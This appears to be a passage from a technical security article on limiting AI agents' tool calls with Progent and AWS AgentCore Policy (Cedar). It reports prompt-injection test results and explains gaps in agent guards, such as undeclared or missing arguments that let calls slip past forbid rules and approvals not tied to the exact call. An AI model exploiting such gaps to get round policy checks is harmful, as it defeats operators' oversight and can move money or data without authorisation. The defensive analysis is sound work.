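Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two sets of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that tools return. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, while ASB has ten scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. To imitate a careless user, the team had Progent approve every expansion automatically.

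On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without any defence, but only 1.0% did with Progent in place. On ASB, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

These are large reductions, particularly since nobody reviewed the expansions. The absolute reduction is smaller for newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence, compared with 0.5% with Progent.

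In another test, a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, and no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read. However, the team assumed a careful reviewer who would never let the agent send money without restricting who could receive it.

The AgentDojo results also show why rules should cover arguments. Another defence removed the tools that a task did not need but did not check the arguments of the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered with more legitimate tasks, because it could only block a tool completely or allow it with any values. A Progent rule that omits `bcc` likewise allows any value in that field.

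Shi and colleagues report no test with undeclared fields. The 1.0% result is good evidence that rules can stop an agent from using the wrong tool or sending money to the wrong person, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could get an invented argument past Progent.

### AgentCore Policy and its generated schemas

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents. Its gateway passes calls from agents to MCP tools, and AgentCore Policy checks each call against the customer's rules. AgentCore Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

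The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language for deciding who may do what. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (August 2026) covered the release of Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also take account of an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now tells customers to write in Dogwood, but every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood and keeps working.

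Cedar has two kinds of rule, `permit` and `forbid`. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies a call if any forbid rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. Cedar has no rule priorities, so a permit rule can never override a forbid rule.

AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the gateway's list of tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and its arguments become typed fields of a record named `context.input`. For example, an integer in the tool's JSON Schema becomes Cedar's `Long` type. When a customer creates a rule, AgentCore checks it against this schema, so it can catch a misspelled argument or a comparison between a number and text before the rule takes effect.

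These checks find mistakes in the arguments a rule mentions, but they don't require the rule to mention every argument. One example in AWS's *Common policy patterns* permits a payment if `paymentMethod` is `credit-card`, with no condition on the amount or the payee. AWS uses it to show how to compare text, not as a complete payment policy, but a reader could easily copy it as one.

### Inputs outside the Cedar schema

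AWS says that `context.input` holds the parameters declared in the tool's definition. The documentation does not explain what the gateway does when a call contains an undeclared parameter, such as `bcc`. The gateway might refuse the call or drop the argument. It might also omit `bcc` from the record it checks but forward the original call, which would be dangerous because the tool would receive a field that the rules did not check.

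Cedar does not settle this either. By default, the application is responsible for making sure that requests match the schema. Cedar's optional tools for this include a parser that checks incoming JSON against the schema. The documentation's example of data the parser would reject contains an undeclared `firstName`, but it also lacks a required field and has a value of the wrong type.

A gateway can do this check separately, before it applies any rules. *MCP Schema Validation Policy* describes an option in MuleSoft's gateway that compares each tool call's arguments with the tool's JSON Schema. The check stops undeclared arguments only if the schema is closed, and MuleSoft supports it only for MCP versions up to June 2025.

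Rule authors cannot easily ban an undeclared field in advance. Cedar's validator warns about conditions that can never be true, such as a test for an attribute that the schema rules out. AgentCore also runs its own logical analysis and rejects some faulty rule sets. It may therefore reject a customer's rule forbidding `bcc` if the tool has not yet declared that field.

### How an error can switch off a forbid rule

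Optional arguments cause a different problem. If a rule reads an argument that is missing from the call, Cedar raises an error and ignores the rule. A comment in Cedar's code describes the decision as made "as if the erroring policy did not exist", and it makes no exception for forbid rules.

Suppose a company wants an agent to rehearse payments but never make them. It writes these two rules, shown here without the gateway's address:

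```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTool___pay",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PayTool___pay",
  resource
)
unless { context.input.dry_run == true };
```

If `dry_run` is true, the forbid rule does not apply and the rehearsal goes ahead. If it is false, the forbid rule blocks the payment. But if the call leaves `dry_run` out, Cedar cannot evaluate the condition and skips the forbid rule. The permit rule still matches, so the agent makes a real payment.

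The remedy is to test for the argument before reading it:

```
unless {
  context.input has dry_run &&
  context.input.dry_run == true
};
```

Now a missing `dry_run` makes the condition false without an error, and the gateway denies the call.

Cedar's validator reports the unsafe version if the schema marks `dry_run` as optional, so AgentCore should catch it when the customer creates the rule. The rule could still become unsafe later, because the short version is valid while `dry_run` is required and will start to fail when the tool's publisher makes the argument optional. Cedar's documentation therefore strongly recommends reviewing rules after a schema change. An error can also occur if a call omits a required argument and nothing has checked the call against the schema.

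Even a valid rule and a well-formed call can produce an error when a sum is too large for Cedar's 64-bit numbers. Cedar would then ignore a rule that forbids payments when `amount + fee` exceeds a limit, even though the total exceeds that limit. The payment tool would probably reject such a large number, but the guard should not depend on that.

Policy authors can avoid most of this danger by putting conditions in permit rules. Cedar also skips a permit rule that fails with an error, but the gateway then denies the call unless another permit rule matches. A ban that must hold whatever other rules allow still has to be a forbid rule, and its author has to test whether each optional argument is present. One Cloud Please, a cloud-computing blog, suggests that developers who run Cedar in their own applications also override an allow decision if the response reports any errors.

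According to AWS, the gateway denies every tool call if it lacks permission to evaluate the rules. A single forbid rule with an error fails open, so a customer who saw the gateway deny everything in a test might wrongly conclude that AgentCore always fails closed.

### Denying arguments by default

Both systems deny tools by default. If a company installs a new tool and writes no rules for it, the agent cannot use it. A new argument on an existing tool gets no such treatment:

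| Call | Progent | AgentCore Policy | A guard that denies arguments by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that no rule allows | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| An allowed tool, with a declared `bcc` that no rule mentions | Passes it on | Passes it on | Blocks it |
| An allowed tool, with an undeclared `bcc` | Outside the formal model | Undocumented | Blocks it |

To deny arguments by default, a guard must also test whether an allow rule names every argument in the call. The rule should match only if it passes this test and all its conditions hold. A rule author who wants to allow any message text would then have to write `body=*`, as Shi and colleagues do in their example.

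Forbid rules must not have this test. Otherwise, an attacker could evade a rule against passwords in the body by adding an argument that the rule does not mention.

Neither Progent's algorithm nor AWS's description of AgentCore includes the test, so for now the rule author has to approximate it. In Cedar, the simplest way is probably one forbid rule per tool that lists every declared argument nobody has approved:

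```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTool___send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input has bcc ||
  context.input has reply_to
};
```

The rule only tests whether the arguments are present, so a missing one causes no error. It also overrides every permit rule for the tool, so the author doesn't have to repeat the list in each of them. AWS limits each rule to 10 KB (*Limitations*), which is enough for about 300 such tests.

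The list needs an update whenever the tool gains an argument. If the publisher adds `attachments`, the old rules remain valid and the gateway lets the new argument through, much as outdated Kubernetes policies let through ephemeral containers. AgentCore's analysis tools are unlikely to help because the rules have not changed, and the tools can show whether a rule change makes the rules more permissive, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

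A short script could take the names of all the tool's arguments from the current schema, remove those that somebody has approved, and write a forbid rule for the rest. A new argument would then stay blocked until a person added it to the approved list. The script has to run before agents can use a new version of the tool, which is easiest to ensure if the operator pins tool definitions.

This method cannot block undeclared arguments, so the gateway still needs a closed schema. It also works less well for fields inside a list, such as an invented `in_file` in an entry of Pi's `edits`, because Cedar has no loops and a rule cannot check the entries one by one. A schema validator handles that better.

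Users will also notice the refusals, because an agent that reads about `bcc` in the tool's description will keep trying to use it if the gateway blocks it. AgentCore avoids this problem for whole tools by omitting from its tool list any tool that the rules would always deny. A gateway could do the same for optional arguments by removing `bcc` from the schema it shows agents. The model would then be unlikely to write the field, and in strict mode it would be unable to.

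Denying unlisted arguments by default is worth this trouble for tools that send data out of the company, move money or delete things. For a tool that searches public web pages, a new `sort_order` argument is unlikely to do harm, and blocking it until somebody reviews it would mostly annoy people.

### Approving the whole call

If a guard asks a person to approve a call with an argument that the rule doesn't mention, the approval, like the rule, can fail to cover every argument. A 2026 security advisory for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) concerned approvals that the software did not tie to the recorded call. Suppose a user approves an e-mail to `accounts`, but the guard records only that the user approved `send_email`. The agent could then use that approval to send a different e-mail, or the same one with a `bcc`.

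An approval should therefore cover the server, the tool and every argument, including those the guard has no rule for. The safest method is to store the complete call before showing it to the user and then run the stored copy, much as Kees Cook proposed for seccomp. If the agent has to resend the call after approval, the guard can compare fingerprints of the new and stored calls and refuse the new one if they differ. The guard should also accept each approval only once, or an agent could repeat an approved payment.

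The guard has to make any changes to a call before it asks the user to approve it. If the user approves a rehearsal and the guard then strips an unknown `dry_run` field, the call that runs is not the one the user approved. The guard must also show the user every field. If a dialog box shows the recipient and subject but hides the "advanced options", the user can't object to a `bcc` among them. If an argument is a file path, the approval should cover the file's contents too.

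Approving each exact call becomes tiresome when an agent makes many similar ones, since changing one word of an e-mail requires a new approval. Progent has users approve rules instead, so one decision can cover many calls. This is reasonable if users can see how much they are permitting. A request to allow "e-mails to accounts" should also list the arguments that the rule does not restrict, because a user who would accept any subject line might object to some `bcc` addresses.
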